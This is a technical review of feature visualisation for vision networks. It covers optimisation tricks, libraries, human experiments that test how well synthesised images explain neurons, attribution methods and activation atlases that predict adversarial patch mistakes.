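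Two neighbouring pixels with values *I*₁ = 3*u* + *v* and *I*₂ = 3*u* − *v* show the effect. Here *u* controls their shared brightness, with a scale of 3, and *v* controls their difference. Suppose that *f* rises as the first pixel brightens and does not depend on the second. In the pixel basis, a gradient step of size ε changes only the first pixel. In the new basis, the gradient is 3 for *u* and 1 for *v*, so the same step raises *I*₁ by 10ε and *I*₂ by 8ε. Both pixels brighten almost equally, and the picture stays smooth.

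The same calculation works for the whole image. If *A* is the matrix that turns *z* into pixels, a step in *z* changes the image by

$$\Delta I=\eta\,AA^{\top}\nabla f(I)$$

The matrix *AA*ᵀ strengthens the smooth part of the gradient and weakens the rough part. Because *A* is invertible, every image still corresponds to exactly one *z*, and the gradient in *z* is zero exactly where the gradient in *I* is. The objective therefore has the same maxima in both bases. However, the optimisation follows a different path and may reach a different maximum, since *f* has many local maxima.

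This technique is called preconditioning. Unlike a penalty, it still lets contrast form between two pixels if the gradient consistently favours it, but more slowly. In the Lucid tutorial, a run on unit 2 of mixed4a reached an objective of 809 in the pixel basis and 1,191 in the decorrelated basis, both after 512 steps. The decorrelated basis raised activation in this run, whereas the transformations made the pictures clearer but lowered activation.

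Olah and his co-authors could not settle whether preconditioning only speeds up the search. Ordinary ascent keeps improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that it is very slowly approaching the same result. But preconditioning seems to reduce high-frequency patterns even without any other remedy. Both could be true, because no one runs the search to the end, and a method that builds smooth structure first will leave a smoother picture when it stops.

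### Several pictures for one channel

Optimisation usually gives one picture, which may show only one of the things that excite a channel. Running it again from different noise may not help, because the search can keep reaching similar maxima. Olah and his co-authors therefore optimised several pictures together and added a term that rewards differences between them.

To compare the pictures they borrowed the Gram matrix from work on artistic style. For one picture, its entry for channels *i* and *j* is

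$$G_{i,j}=\sum_{x,y}a_i(x,y)\,a_j(x,y)$$

This number is large when the two channels are active at the same positions. It does not depend on where in the picture this happens, so moving an object sideways hardly changes the matrix, while changing its texture does. The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between the matrices of different pictures *A* and *B*, each written out as one long vector:

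$$C_{\text{diversity}}=-\sum_{A}\sum_{B\neq A}\frac{\mathrm{vec}(G_A)\cdot\mathrm{vec}(G_B)}{\lVert\mathrm{vec}(G_A)\rVert\,\lVert\mathrm{vec}(G_B)\rVert}$$

The program maximises the diversity term together with the usual objective. In a Lucid notebook for unit 9 of mixed5a, it optimises four pictures at once, with a weight of 100 on the diversity term. For this unit, the diverse set showed several types of ball, while the single picture had shown one.

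Unit 143 of mixed4a shows how the diversity term can correct a mistaken reading. Its single picture contains two eyes and edges that curve only downwards, so a viewer might conclude that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. In the diverse set, some pictures have no eyes and one has edges that curve upwards, but all share the texture of fur. If the unit detects fur, furry surfaces without a head should excite it too, and the photographs, including the one of the fur-like spoon, are broadly consistent with this.

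Pushing the pictures to differ can also add things unrelated to the channel, commonly eyes. This probably does not affect the interpretation of unit 143, which depends on pictures in which the eyes are missing. The differences may also be unnatural. For example, the pictures for the ball unit do not separate footballs from golf or tennis balls as cleanly as sorted photographs would. Sometimes the pictures share no theme, which raises the question of whether the neuron is the right thing to study.

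### Lucid and Lucent

Lucid divides the job into an objective, a way of storing the image, a list of transformations and a routine that runs the loop. A user can change each without touching the others. The following program, adapted from the tutorial, makes a picture for unit 476 of mixed4a:

```python
import lucid.modelzoo.vision_models as models
import lucid.optvis.objectives as objectives
import lucid.optvis.param as param
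import lucid.optvis.transform as transform
import lucid.optvis.render as render

model = models.InceptionV1()
model.load_graphdef()                  # load the trained network

# Objective: one channel, before the cut at zero
obj = objectives.channel("mixed4a_pre_relu", 476)

# Image: 128 x 128 pixels, Fourier basis, decorrelated colours
image = lambda: param.image(128, fft=True, decorrelate=True)

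# Transformations: random changes before each step
changes = [transform.pad(16),
           transform.jitter(8),
           transform.random_rotate(range(-5, 6)),
           transform.jitter(2)]

# Rendering: run the loop and display the result
render.render_vis(model, obj, image, transforms=changes)
```

A user can compare the pixel basis with the Fourier basis by setting `fft` and `decorrelate` to `False` and running the program again. Emptying the list of transformations shows the noise.

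Lucid also lets users add objectives together. One notebook combines unit 111 of mixed4b, labelled "large fluffy" in the comments, with unit 476 of mixed4a, labelled "art". Separately, the two objectives reached 791 and 1,147, a total of 1,938, but the joint picture reached only 1,273, so it must excite at least one of the channels much less than a picture made for that channel alone. To morph smoothly between two channels, researchers can build each picture from a part of its own and some coarse parts that all the pictures share, which keeps the objects lined up from one picture to the next.

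According to its project page, Lucid is research code that volunteers maintain. It does not support TensorFlow 2, the newer version of the Google software it runs on, and many researchers now use PyTorch instead. Lucent adapts Lucid for PyTorch, and its documentation shows the same division into objectives, parameterisations, transformations and rendering. Lucent's developers are not affiliated with Lucid's and describe their library as "pre-alpha".

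Anyone who uses Lucent to check the Distill results should first check its copy of InceptionV1. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) reports that the copy differed slightly from the original in local response normalisation, a step that scales an activation according to the activity of nearby channels. The differences significantly changed the model's behaviour. Gorton corrected them for her own experiments and submitted the correction to Lucent. A picture from the uncorrected version may show its channel accurately, but that channel belongs to a slightly different network from the one in the Distill articles.

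### Deeper networks and vision transformers

The 2017 recipe worked well on InceptionV1 but poorly on many later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues used it to make ten pictures for each ImageNet class from a vision transformer, a newer kind of network. On average, these pictures had far more energy in high frequencies than photographs do. They did not see this in older convolutional networks such as VGG. They suspect that in very deep networks, giving low frequencies extra weight no longer suppresses the noise, however many transformations one adds.

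Their method, MACO, fixes the amount of energy at each frequency. Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. In the formula

$$z=r\,e^{i\varphi}$$

*r* is the magnitude and φ is the phase. MACO sets *r* to the average magnitude over an image collection such as ImageNet and optimises only φ. Fel and colleagues chose to optimise the phase because people recognise objects mainly by phase. Fixing the magnitude halves the number of values to optimise, and the method has no penalty weight to tune. It needs only two transformations, random noise and random crops that cover about a quarter of the image on average. In their tests, it ran for 256 steps.

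The 2017 basis and MACO both use the Fourier transform, but only MACO changes the optima. The 2017 basis can still produce every image, while MACO excludes any whose spectrum differs from the average. If a network has learned to rely on a fine pattern that is rare in photographs, MACO may be unable to draw it at full strength. Fel and colleagues concede this, and add that realistic pictures do not necessarily explain a network well.

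Their measurements again show that activation can rise while realism falls. For one vision transformer, removing the crops and the noise raised the average class score from about 5 to 11.7 but made the pictures less like photographs of the class. MACO's pictures also transferred better to other networks. The classifier VGG16 recognised 90% of the pictures MACO made from a ResNet, compared with 20% for the 2017 method. On another measure of realism, which compares the distributions of synthetic and real images, the two methods differed by less than 2% for the same ResNet. Fel and colleagues also tested 174 people, who predicted the responses of output units better with MACO's pictures than with those of the 2017 method.

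A vision transformer has no channels in the convolutional sense, so the objective needs adapting. The network cuts the image into patches and represents each patch by a list of numbers, 768 of them in the common model ViT-B16. At each layer, a mechanism called attention passes information between patches, and a feed-forward step then processes each patch separately. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, treated one entry of this list, taken across all patches, as the counterpart of a channel and maximised its sum:

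$$f(I)=\sum_p A_{l,p}[i]$$

where *A_{l,p}* is the list for patch *p* at layer *l* and *i* is the chosen entry.

The images depended heavily on which list the researchers chose. When Ghiasi and colleagues maximised entries of the keys, queries and values, the lists that attention uses, they got high-frequency patterns that looked much the same in early and late layers. The feed-forward step temporarily expands each list from 768 to 3,072 numbers, and maximising entries of this longer list produced clear pictures. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the shorter lists combine several concepts in each entry, while the longer one has room to represent them separately. They tried the method on 38 transformer models.

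In one of their examples, the picture synthesised for a feature in the fifth layer looked like gravel. The photograph from the validation set that excited the feature most showed a lizard on a gravel road, so from that photograph alone the feature could have been a lizard detector. A map of the activation showed that the feature responded to the patches with gravel and not to those with the lizard.

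Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, met a similar problem in the final features of transformers. They select the six neurons that contribute most to a prediction, use MACO to make one picture that excites all six, and find words that match the picture. To check whether a picture preserves what drove the prediction, they measured how accurately the classifier labelled it. The accuracy was 0.92 for ResNet-50 but 0.11 for a vision transformer. It rose to 0.99 when they first split the transformer's features with a sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. MACO could therefore work on the transformer when given a suitable target, and the choice of neurons explains part of the earlier failure.

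### Matching photographs and other recent uses

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) synthesises images whose activations are distributed like those of reference images, instead of maximising activation. The references are photographs of a class or the image patches that most excite a neuron. For each channel in a few layers, the method sorts the activations of the synthetic image and of the references, pairs them by rank, and adjusts the synthetic image to reduce the squared differences. An image crowded with copies of one pattern has more high activations than a photograph, so the method discourages the repetition seen in many earlier synthetic images. For neurons in hidden layers, it also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the neuron, so that the grass behind a bird, for example, does not appear in the image for a beak detector.

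When ResNet-50 was used to synthesise pictures of ImageNet classes, it assigned the intended label to 99.9% of VITAL's pictures and 29.4% of MACO's. CLIP, a separate model, recognised 66.6% and 12.9% respectively. Participants in a 58-person study also rated VITAL's pictures as clearer. But VITAL is much closer to the photographic end of the scale than MACO. If all the reference patches for a neuron contain grass, only the relevance estimate keeps grass out of the picture, so the picture is only as reliable as that estimate.

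The figure for MACO is hard to reconcile with the results of Fel and colleagues, who found that other networks recognised most of the pictures that the group made from a ResNet. The two groups used different versions of ResNet and different resolutions, 224 pixels for Görgün and colleagues and 512 for Fel and colleagues. Until someone repeats both tests under the same settings, we can't conclude much about MACO in general from either number.

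The older method is also still used. *SALVE* (2025) makes pictures for sparse-autoencoder features using a total-variation penalty, a penalty on large pixel values and random transformations. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) uses the same objectives, procedure and number of steps (1,000) for three convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

Researchers have also applied the method to models that predict brain activity from images. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, synthesised still images for seven brain regions in such a model. From V1, the first visual area of the cortex, to V4, the patterns grew larger and more complex, as do the patterns these areas respond to in the brain. For the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, the synthesised images raised the predicted activity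 about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. Bladon and Bent therefore regard these images as exaggerated stimuli and not as typical examples of what the region prefers.

*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) reports a similar gap for another brain model. The best natural images produced predicted responses about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, while the synthesised ones reached 6.5 to 10.3, depending on the region. No one has compared the model with a real brain at predicted responses this high. The paper therefore presents the pictures as showing what tends to raise each predicted response, and warns that they do not show that the model represents faces or scenes as categories.

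## Experiments on whether synthesised images can be trusted

*Feature Visualization* gives a reason for preferring synthesised images to photographs: "Optimization isolates the causes of behavior from mere correlations." On this argument, everything in a synthesised image is there because it raised the activation, and so helps cause the response.

The argument fits plain gradient ascent better than the procedure researchers use, in which penalties, random shifts and the choice of basis also shape the picture. It also does not show that people will interpret the picture correctly. Researchers can test this by asking people to predict a neuron's responses. Someone who knows what makes the neuron fire should be able to say which of two new photographs activates it more, and how covering part of a photograph changes its activation.

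### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran the first kind of test on 45 channels of InceptionV1. All ten participants knew convolutional networks. For each channel, a participant saw nine reference images that excite it strongly and nine that push its value far below zero, measured before the network sets negative values to zero. The participant then chose which of two new photographs excites the channel more. The researchers took these photographs from opposite ends of the channel's range to make the choice as easy as possible.

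Participants chose correctly 82% (±4) of the time with synthesised reference images and 92% (±2) with photographs. They also answered almost four seconds faster on average with photographs. Without references, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. The synthesised images therefore carry information about the channels, but the photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline, carry more.

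A second experiment used 80 channels and 23 people, including 13 laypeople. With the same number of reference images, accuracy was 91% for photographs and 72% for synthesised images. Laypeople did about as well as experts, so inexperience does not explain the ten-point drop for synthesised images from the first experiment. When participants saw only one strongly exciting image, accuracy was 73% for photographs and 64% for synthesised images. Readers are in roughly the same position when an article prints a single synthesised picture per channel.

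Critics had also suspected that published pictures come from unusually clear units. Researchers had hand-picked nine of the 45 channels in the first experiment as easy to interpret. Participants did only slightly better on these than on the randomly chosen ones.

The test images are photographs, which might seem to give photographs an unfair advantage as explanations. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose is to explain how the network responds to natural images. That is reasonable, but the task also rewards knowledge of things that merely accompany the cause of a response. If a channel responds to feathers, its top photographs will mostly show birds, and a participant can match birds with birds without knowing whether feathers, beaks or sky excite the channel. The result therefore shows that photographs are better for this kind of prediction, not that synthesised images fail to isolate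 causes.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) took a photograph that strongly excites a channel of InceptionV1 and made two copies, each with a square of 90 × 90 pixels painted over in a uniform colour. They placed one square to keep the activation as high as possible and the other to make it as low as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that excites the channel more. Because both copies show the same subject, matching a bird with a bird does not help, and participants have to know which part of the image matters.

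The experiment involved 323 people recruited online, with 50 people for each type of reference image in the main comparison. Participants who saw synthesised images chose correctly 67% of the time, give or take 4 points. Scores were 66% to 67% for those who saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthesised images, or photographs blurred everywhere except one important patch, and 60% for those who saw no references. Synthesised images had no advantage over the other reference images, though they should have had a clear one if they isolate causes in a way that people can use.

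Even the gain over no references is modest. A person who knew nothing about the channel would score about 63% by always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered, or by always choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied patch. Two of the paper's authors took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the recruits, so carelessness does not explain the low scores.

However, the square covers about 16% of a picture 224 pixels wide, so a square over a dog's eye may also hide much of its face. Synthesised images are promising mainly because they can distinguish an eye detector from a face detector, and this test may be too coarse to measure that. The test also included only 18 channels, and accuracy varied widely between them.

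### Larger and newer networks

Both studies used InceptionV1, the network for which Olah and his co-authors developed the method. There were reasons to expect larger networks to be easier to understand. A network with more units might not need to use one unit to represent several things, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the task in which people choose between two photographs, this time with nine networks. It tested 84 randomly chosen units per network. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about one million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

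No network's units were easier to interpret than GoogLeNet's. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for every network. They scored lower with synthesised images in every network where the researchers tested these, and there was some sign that these scores fell as the networks' classification accuracy rose. The study was designed to detect differences of about ten points, so smaller ones may exist.

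Synthesised images from a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples were significantly more helpful than those from the ordinary ResNet-50. This fits the suspicion that adversarial patterns contribute to the noise in such images. Photographs were still far more helpful than synthesised images for the adversarially trained network.

The most damaging result came when the researchers made the task slightly harder for two versions of ResNet-50, replacing the most extreme test photographs with ones around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthesised images as references and also dropped sharply with photographs, even though an image at the 99th percentile still excites the unit more than 99% of images do. People who have seen either kind of reference can therefore recognise the extremes, but know little about the lower range, where Oikarinen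 and Weng located most of a channel's effect.

### Paths through the network

These experiments depend on what people notice in a picture. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) instead compares how InceptionV1 processes photographs and synthesised images. If an image synthesised for the class "airplane" shows what the network responds to in photographs of airplanes, it should activate many of the same hidden neurons, such as wing detectors.

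They chose ten classes at random and made ten images for each class's output unit. For each layer, they measured the rank correlation *r* between the activations that two images produce, and rescaled the result:

$$\text{similarity}=\frac{r_{\text{synthesised, same class}}-r_{\text{different classes}}}{r_{\text{same class}}-r_{\text{different classes}}}$$

The first term compares synthesised images with photographs of the same class, and the other terms compare photographs with each other. A score of 1 means a synthesised airplane is as similar to a photographed airplane as two photographed airplanes are to each other. A score of 0 means the synthesised airplane is no more similar to a photographed airplane than a photographed pizza is.

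The score stayed near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. To check whether any unfamiliar image would score as low, Geirhos and colleagues also tested photographs of things outside the ImageNet classes. In all but the last few layers, two such photographs of the same kind of thing were much more alike than a synthesised image and a photograph of its class.

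Geirhos and colleagues conclude that synthesised images do not explain how networks process natural ones, which goes further than their measurement allows. The correlation treats each position separately (112 × 112 × 64 = 802,816 values in the first layer), so an image with wings in unusual places can score poorly even if it excites the wing detectors. An image that isolates what causes a response should also differ from photographs, because it leaves out the sky and runway that photographs of airplanes often share. Still, a score near 0 in the middle layers is hard to reconcile with the idea that the images show how the network usually arrives at a response. The test covered only output units, so it is unclear whether the same holds for images made for hidden channels.

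A good score would not prove an image reliable either. Geirhos and colleagues describe a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A synthesised image of realistic cows on grass would pass the test but wrongly suggest that the unit responds to cows. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

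### What a maximum can guarantee

The same paper makes a mathematical argument that would hold even if the optimisation worked perfectly. Let *f* be a unit's activation as a function of the image, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A perfect visualisation gives the images where *f* is lowest and highest, and its values there. The argument is about how well someone can predict *f* for any other image from this information.

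A person who always guesses halfway between the lowest and highest values is never wrong by more than half the range. Geirhos and colleagues prove that for neural networks in general, no method of reading the visualisation can guarantee anything better. Two functions of a single input *x* between 0 and 1 show why:

$$f_1(x)=\max(0,\,2x-1),\qquad f_2(x)=1-\max(0,\,1-2x)$$

Both functions are 0 at *x* = 0 and 1 at *x* = 1, so they can have the same visualisation. But at *x* = ½ the first is 0 and the second is 1, so any prediction for that point will be wrong by at least ½ for one of them. Each function needs only one ReLU, so the problem arises even in very simple networks. A guarantee requires strong extra knowledge, for example that the function is a straight line in one variable.

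This is a worst-case result, and it does not establish how often trained networks contain such misleading units. It is consistent with the 82% that participants scored in the first experiment. Their way of reading pictures may suit many of the units in InceptionV1, but the theorem implies that they can't tell which ones from the picture alone. The argument also applies to the photographs that excite a unit most, so it is no reason to prefer them to synthesised images.

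Geirhos and colleagues tested the prediction that units with simpler behaviour should be easier to interpret, using 84 units of InceptionV1 and the human scores from the study of nine networks. People tended to do better on units whose gradient changed direction less in the first steps of the optimisation, with a rank correlation of −0.36 between the angle of change and the score. A second measure of simplicity, based on the whole path of the optimisation, showed no relation to the scores, so the evidence is preliminary.

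### Methods tuned until the pictures made sense

An essay on the website Explainable Intelligent Systems argues that clear pictures are weak evidence that a network's features are intelligible. Researchers modify the program that adjusts the pixels to raise the activation, and they keep the changes that make its pictures easier to understand. The essay compares this to a psychologist who tries one analysis after another until a result becomes statistically significant. Such work is useful for exploring, but to test a hypothesis researchers need to fix the procedure in advance.

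The objection is strongest for the high-frequency patterns that most of the adjustments are meant to remove. Units respond strongly to these patterns, and no one has conclusively ruled out that the patterns contribute to the response to photographs. Researchers who remove them may therefore be removing part of what causes that response.

The quality of synthesised images depends heavily on the settings used to make them. These images usually excite a channel about ten times as strongly as its top photographs do. When Borowski and colleagues stopped the optimisation once the images matched the photographs in strength of excitation, the pictures had little contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. In the study of nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues found that settings chosen for GoogLeNet did not suit other networks, and that even two units in the same layer could need different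 ones. They left synthesised images for vision transformers out of the study. The method of Ghiasi and colleagues did produce clear pictures, but one of its steps adds so much noise that, in their view, it amounts to a random search. Without that step, the pictures became unintelligible.

This is a good reason not to infer from clear pictures that a network has clear features, but it does not explain the human results. Borowski and colleagues applied an existing method mostly to randomly chosen channels and scored people's predictions about photographs. If the pictures had merely looked sensible, with no connection to the channel, participants would have scored near 50%.

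### The picture as a variable name

Defenders of synthesised images can reply that these tests set too high a standard. A variable name such as `wheel_speed` gives programmers reading unfamiliar code a rough idea of what the variable holds. They don't expect to predict every value from the name, and they check it against the lines that set and use the variable. A synthesised image can label a channel in the same way while a researcher studies the channel's weights, the photographs that activate it and its responses to new images. *Feature Visualization* itself warned that the method would never give a satisfactory understanding on its own.

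This defence almost fully answers the theorem, since a label doesn't have to determine a function. It also greatly weakens the comparison of paths, because a label can be useful without resembling a typical photograph. It answers the human studies less well, because a label has to point to the right thing, and photographs did this faster and more accurately than synthesised images. A wrong label can mislead a researcher well beyond the channel itself, because they will use it to interpret every weight that enters or leaves the channel. The defence also gives up the original claim that a picture isolates the cause by itself, since it relies on other evidence to check the picture.

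The benefit of combining methods depends on which ones researchers combine. In the occlusion test by Zimmermann and colleagues, participants who saw five photographs and four synthesised images together did no better than those who saw only one kind. But both kinds come from the top of the channel's range, so they may leave out the same information. In the first experiment on choosing between photographs, one kind sometimes helped where the other didn't. For unit 451 of mixed4d, only four of the ten participants chose correctly with synthesised images and nine with photographs, while for unit 844 of mixed5b it was the other way round. Ten answers per unit are too few to settle much, but they are a reason to look at both kinds. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend combining synthesised images with other methods, and using the images to form hypotheses rather than confirm them.

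## Viewing a whole layer at once

Any photograph excites many channels at once, so even an accurate label for one channel describes only a small part of a layer's response. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* introduced several ways to display the whole response to one photograph. A year later, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* extended this to many photographs. Both articles use synthesised images as labels, so their displays share the weaknesses that the experiments with people revealed in such images.

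### Pictures in place of channel numbers

At each position in mixed4d, the network computes 528 activations, one per channel. A semantic dictionary pairs each activation with a synthesised image for its channel and sorts the pairs by activation strength. The reader sees a row of pictures instead of a list of channel numbers. Many of the pictures resemble something a person could name, such as a floppy ear, a dog's snout or fur.

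Olah and his co-authors preferred pictures to words because words lose detail. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how droopy and long the ear is and in what surrounds it. Other patterns are familiar but have no good name, such as the column of shimmering light the sun makes on rippling water.

An activation grid covers every position in a layer, unlike a semantic dictionary, which covers one at a time. For each position, the program treats the whole list of activations as a direction, synthesises one picture that excites the channels in roughly those proportions, and places it at that position. For mixed4d this gives 14 × 14 = 196 small pictures. The program can also scale each picture by the overall strength of the activations, so that weaker responses take up less space.

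Olah and Satyanarayan followed the photograph of the puppy and the kitten through the layers in this way. The early grid contains simple combinations of edges. Later grids contain rich textures and three-dimensional structure, and then snouts, heads, legs and ears, including the puppy's floppy ear.

The grids look smoother than the activations alone would make them. *Activation Grids*, a notebook that accompanies the article, first optimises each picture separately, with confusing results: some dog snouts can face left and others right. The improved version sorts the positions into six overlapping groups and builds each picture from one part unique to it and another shared with similar positions. Each picture can still take any form, but the optimisation finds matching pictures more easily. The method is therefore partly responsible when a snout continues neatly from one cell to the next.

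### Estimating what each activation contributes

A grid shows what a layer responds to, but not which responses affect the label. To estimate this, Olah and his co-authors multiplied each activation *a* by the gradient of the class score *s*, which is the rate at which the score rises as that activation rises:

$$\text{attribution}=a\times\frac{\partial s}{\partial a}$$

The product estimates how much the score would fall if the activation dropped to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant.

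In an invented case with two positions and two channels, the score for "Labrador retriever" rises by 0.5 for each unit of the floppy-ear channel and falls by 0.5 for each unit of a striped-fur channel.

| Position | Floppy ear | Striped fur | Total for position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy's head | 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Kitten's head | 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 2 × (−0.5) = −1.0 | 0.0 |
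| Total for channel | 3.0 | −1.5 | 1.5 |

Attribution by position adds up the channels at each place, which gives the last column. It shows that the evidence for a Labrador is at the puppy's head, but not that the ear is the reason. It also makes the kitten's head look irrelevant, because two opposite contributions cancel there. Attribution by channel adds up the positions instead, which gives the last row. This singles out the floppy-ear channel, but the total doesn't show that a third of it comes from the kitten, where the detector has misfired.

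Keeping every product separate would avoid both problems, but mixed4d has 196 × 528 = 103,488 products for each photograph. Even the list of channels has a long tail of small contributions, which Olah and his co-authors estimate would take a person hours to go through.

The same rule works between two hidden layers if a later channel replaces the class score. It can show, for example, which channels in an earlier layer contributed most to the floppy-ear detector. Max pooling creates noise and checkerboard patterns in the gradient, so Olah and his co-authors had to alter the gradient for the maps by position. They shared it among the pooled positions in proportion to their activations and cancelled out the checkerboards. The maps are therefore cleaner than the formula alone would produce.

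### Groups of neurons for one photograph

Activations can be divided up by groups of channels as well as by position or single channel. Many channels often rise and fall together over the same part of a photograph, so a display could treat them as one unit. Olah and his co-authors found such groups with non-negative matrix factorisation.

They wrote the layer's activations as a matrix *A* with one row per position and one column per channel, so that for mixed4d it has 196 rows and 528 columns. The program then looks for two smaller matrices, with no negative entries, whose product is as close to *A* as possible:

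$$A\approx SC,\qquad S\ge 0,\quad C\ge 0$$

With six groups, *S* has 196 rows and six columns. Each column maps where in the photograph one group is active. *C* has six rows and 528 columns, and each row gives the mixture of channels that makes up one group. A row of *C* is a direction, so the program can synthesise a picture for it. Together the two matrices hold 4,344 numbers, about 4% of the original count.

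A group's attribution is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by its gradient. One published run divided mixed4d into six groups for the puppy and the kitten. The two groups furthest to the left each added about 3.75 to the score for "Labrador retriever" and slightly lowered the score for "tiger cat". The group furthest to the right lowered the Labrador score by 2.12 and raised the cat score by 0.77. Another group lowered both scores.

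Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the restriction suits them. It also means that groups can only add to each other, never cancel. Olah and his co-authors accepted a less exact fit because the groups seemed, by eye, more independent and more meaningful. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, measured the trade-off on photographs from one class at a time. They compared non-negative factorisation with principal component analysis (PCA), which allows negative values, and with K-means clustering, which assigns each activation vector to a single group. For a ResNet-50, the relative error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for non-negative factorisation and 0.66 for K-means. When they changed the sample of photographs, the directions from PCA shifted much more than those from the other two methods.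 Non-negative factorisation was therefore nearly as accurate as PCA and much more stable. Unlike K-means, it can also describe a place that contains both fur and an ear.

The groups fit only the photograph they come from. Six mixtures of channels chosen to describe a puppy and a kitten leave out most of what the network computes for a vase of flowers. The best six would change even for another photograph of a puppy if the background were different. A reader who studies ten photographs therefore has ten sets of groups, and "group 3" in one set may not correspond to any group in another.

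*CRAFT* (2022) avoids this by factorising the activations of crops from many images together. For a new image, it keeps the directions in *C* fixed and solves only for the amounts in *S*. Sparse autoencoders learn one much larger set of directions for all images.

### Building an activation atlas

An activation atlas combines many photographs without looking for groups that recur. Carter and colleagues built theirs as follows:

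1. Run a million randomly chosen ImageNet training photographs through InceptionV1.
2. Pick one position at random in each photograph, away from the edges, and record all the layer's activations there. In mixed4c this gives a million lists of 512 numbers.
3. Use UMAP, a program that places similar lists near each other, to lay them out as dots on a flat map.
4. Draw a grid over the map and average the activations of all the dots in each cell.
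5. Synthesise a picture for each average and put it in its cell.
6. Compute the attribution of every dot to every class and average these too, so that each cell can carry the name of the class it most supports.

For step 5, Carter and colleagues changed the usual objective. If *v* is the average and *h* the activations that the picture produces, the usual objective is *h* · *v*, which a picture can raise by exciting a few channels very strongly. They used

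$$\frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)^{n}}$$

which also rewards the right proportions. With two channels and *v* = (3, 4), for example, activations of (10, 0) score 30 on the usual objective and beat the exact match (3, 4), which scores 25. With *n* = 1, the new objective gives 18 and 25, so the exact match wins.

In the atlas of mixed4c, animal heads fill one corner. Fur lies below them, followed by legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, beaches and water. Regions of text, people and fruit are on the other side. Few ImageNet classes are for people, but people appear in many of the photographs, and the cells with people support classes such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". Skin colour varies little across that region, which Carter and colleagues suspect reflects the training photographs. The water cells support "starfish" and "stingray" although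 they show no animal, so at this depth the background alone already counts as evidence for a sea creature.

The map can show only combinations of activations that occur in the sample. Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 photographs were often enough, but a rare combination may still be lost in the averaging. A different layout program or grid size can produce a different map, and positions in one layer's map do not correspond to positions in another's. Carter and colleagues also tried ordinary clustering, which would guarantee that each average lies near real activations, but rejected it because the pictures looked worse. Critics of feature visualisation object to the same habit of choosing methods by how their pictures look.

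### Predicting the network's mistakes

A map like this can be persuasive but wrong, so Carter and colleagues used it to make predictions that could turn out to be false. They made an atlas for a single class by keeping only the activations that support that class. Carter described the atlas for "red fox" as including pointed ears and white snouts, but also woods and snow. The team then compared pairs of similar classes by arranging the pictures according to how much more each picture supports one class than the other.

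When "snorkel" was compared with "scuba diver", the scuba side included something round, shiny and metallic that supported "steam locomotive" even more strongly. The network seemed to use the same detector for locomotives and air tanks. When "grey whale" was compared with "great white shark", the shark side included something like a baseball. Carter and colleagues suggested that one detector responds both to red stitching on a white ball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When "frying pan" was compared with "wok", the wok side included noodles.

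Each of these can be tested. If the baseball-like feature supports "great white shark", pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale should change the label to shark. In the published example, a small baseball did this, and a larger one changed the label to "baseball". The noodles lay nearer the middle of their comparison, so adding them should have less effect, and in the published example it did.

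Carter and colleagues then tested ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 photographs of the starting class. The network's label changed to the predicted class for about two in five photographs, or about one in two when the researchers could choose the best corner and size for the patch. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* reports success rates of 45% for noodles and up to 93% for some patches that exploit a shared detector.

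The baseball is the most impressive case because hardly anyone would have guessed it from the class names or from photographs of sharks. Carter and colleagues also compared each patch with random noise to check that it did more than cover up the whale. This control is only a weak test of whether the stitching matters, though. A plain white ball would have shown whether any pale round object is enough. The researchers chose the comparisons by eye and warned that many reveal no such patch, so the success rates apply to promising cases, not to atlas predictions in general.

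Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, repeated the three atlas experiments and six similar ones on a ResNet18, without using an atlas or having a person choose the patches. Their program first synthesises patches that cause the mistake, then searches a collection of 265,457 images, nearly all of them natural, for those that produce similar activations. In all nine cases it found patches that worked, usually with features like those in the earlier work. InceptionV1 is therefore not the only network that makes such confusions, and they can be found faster without an atlas.

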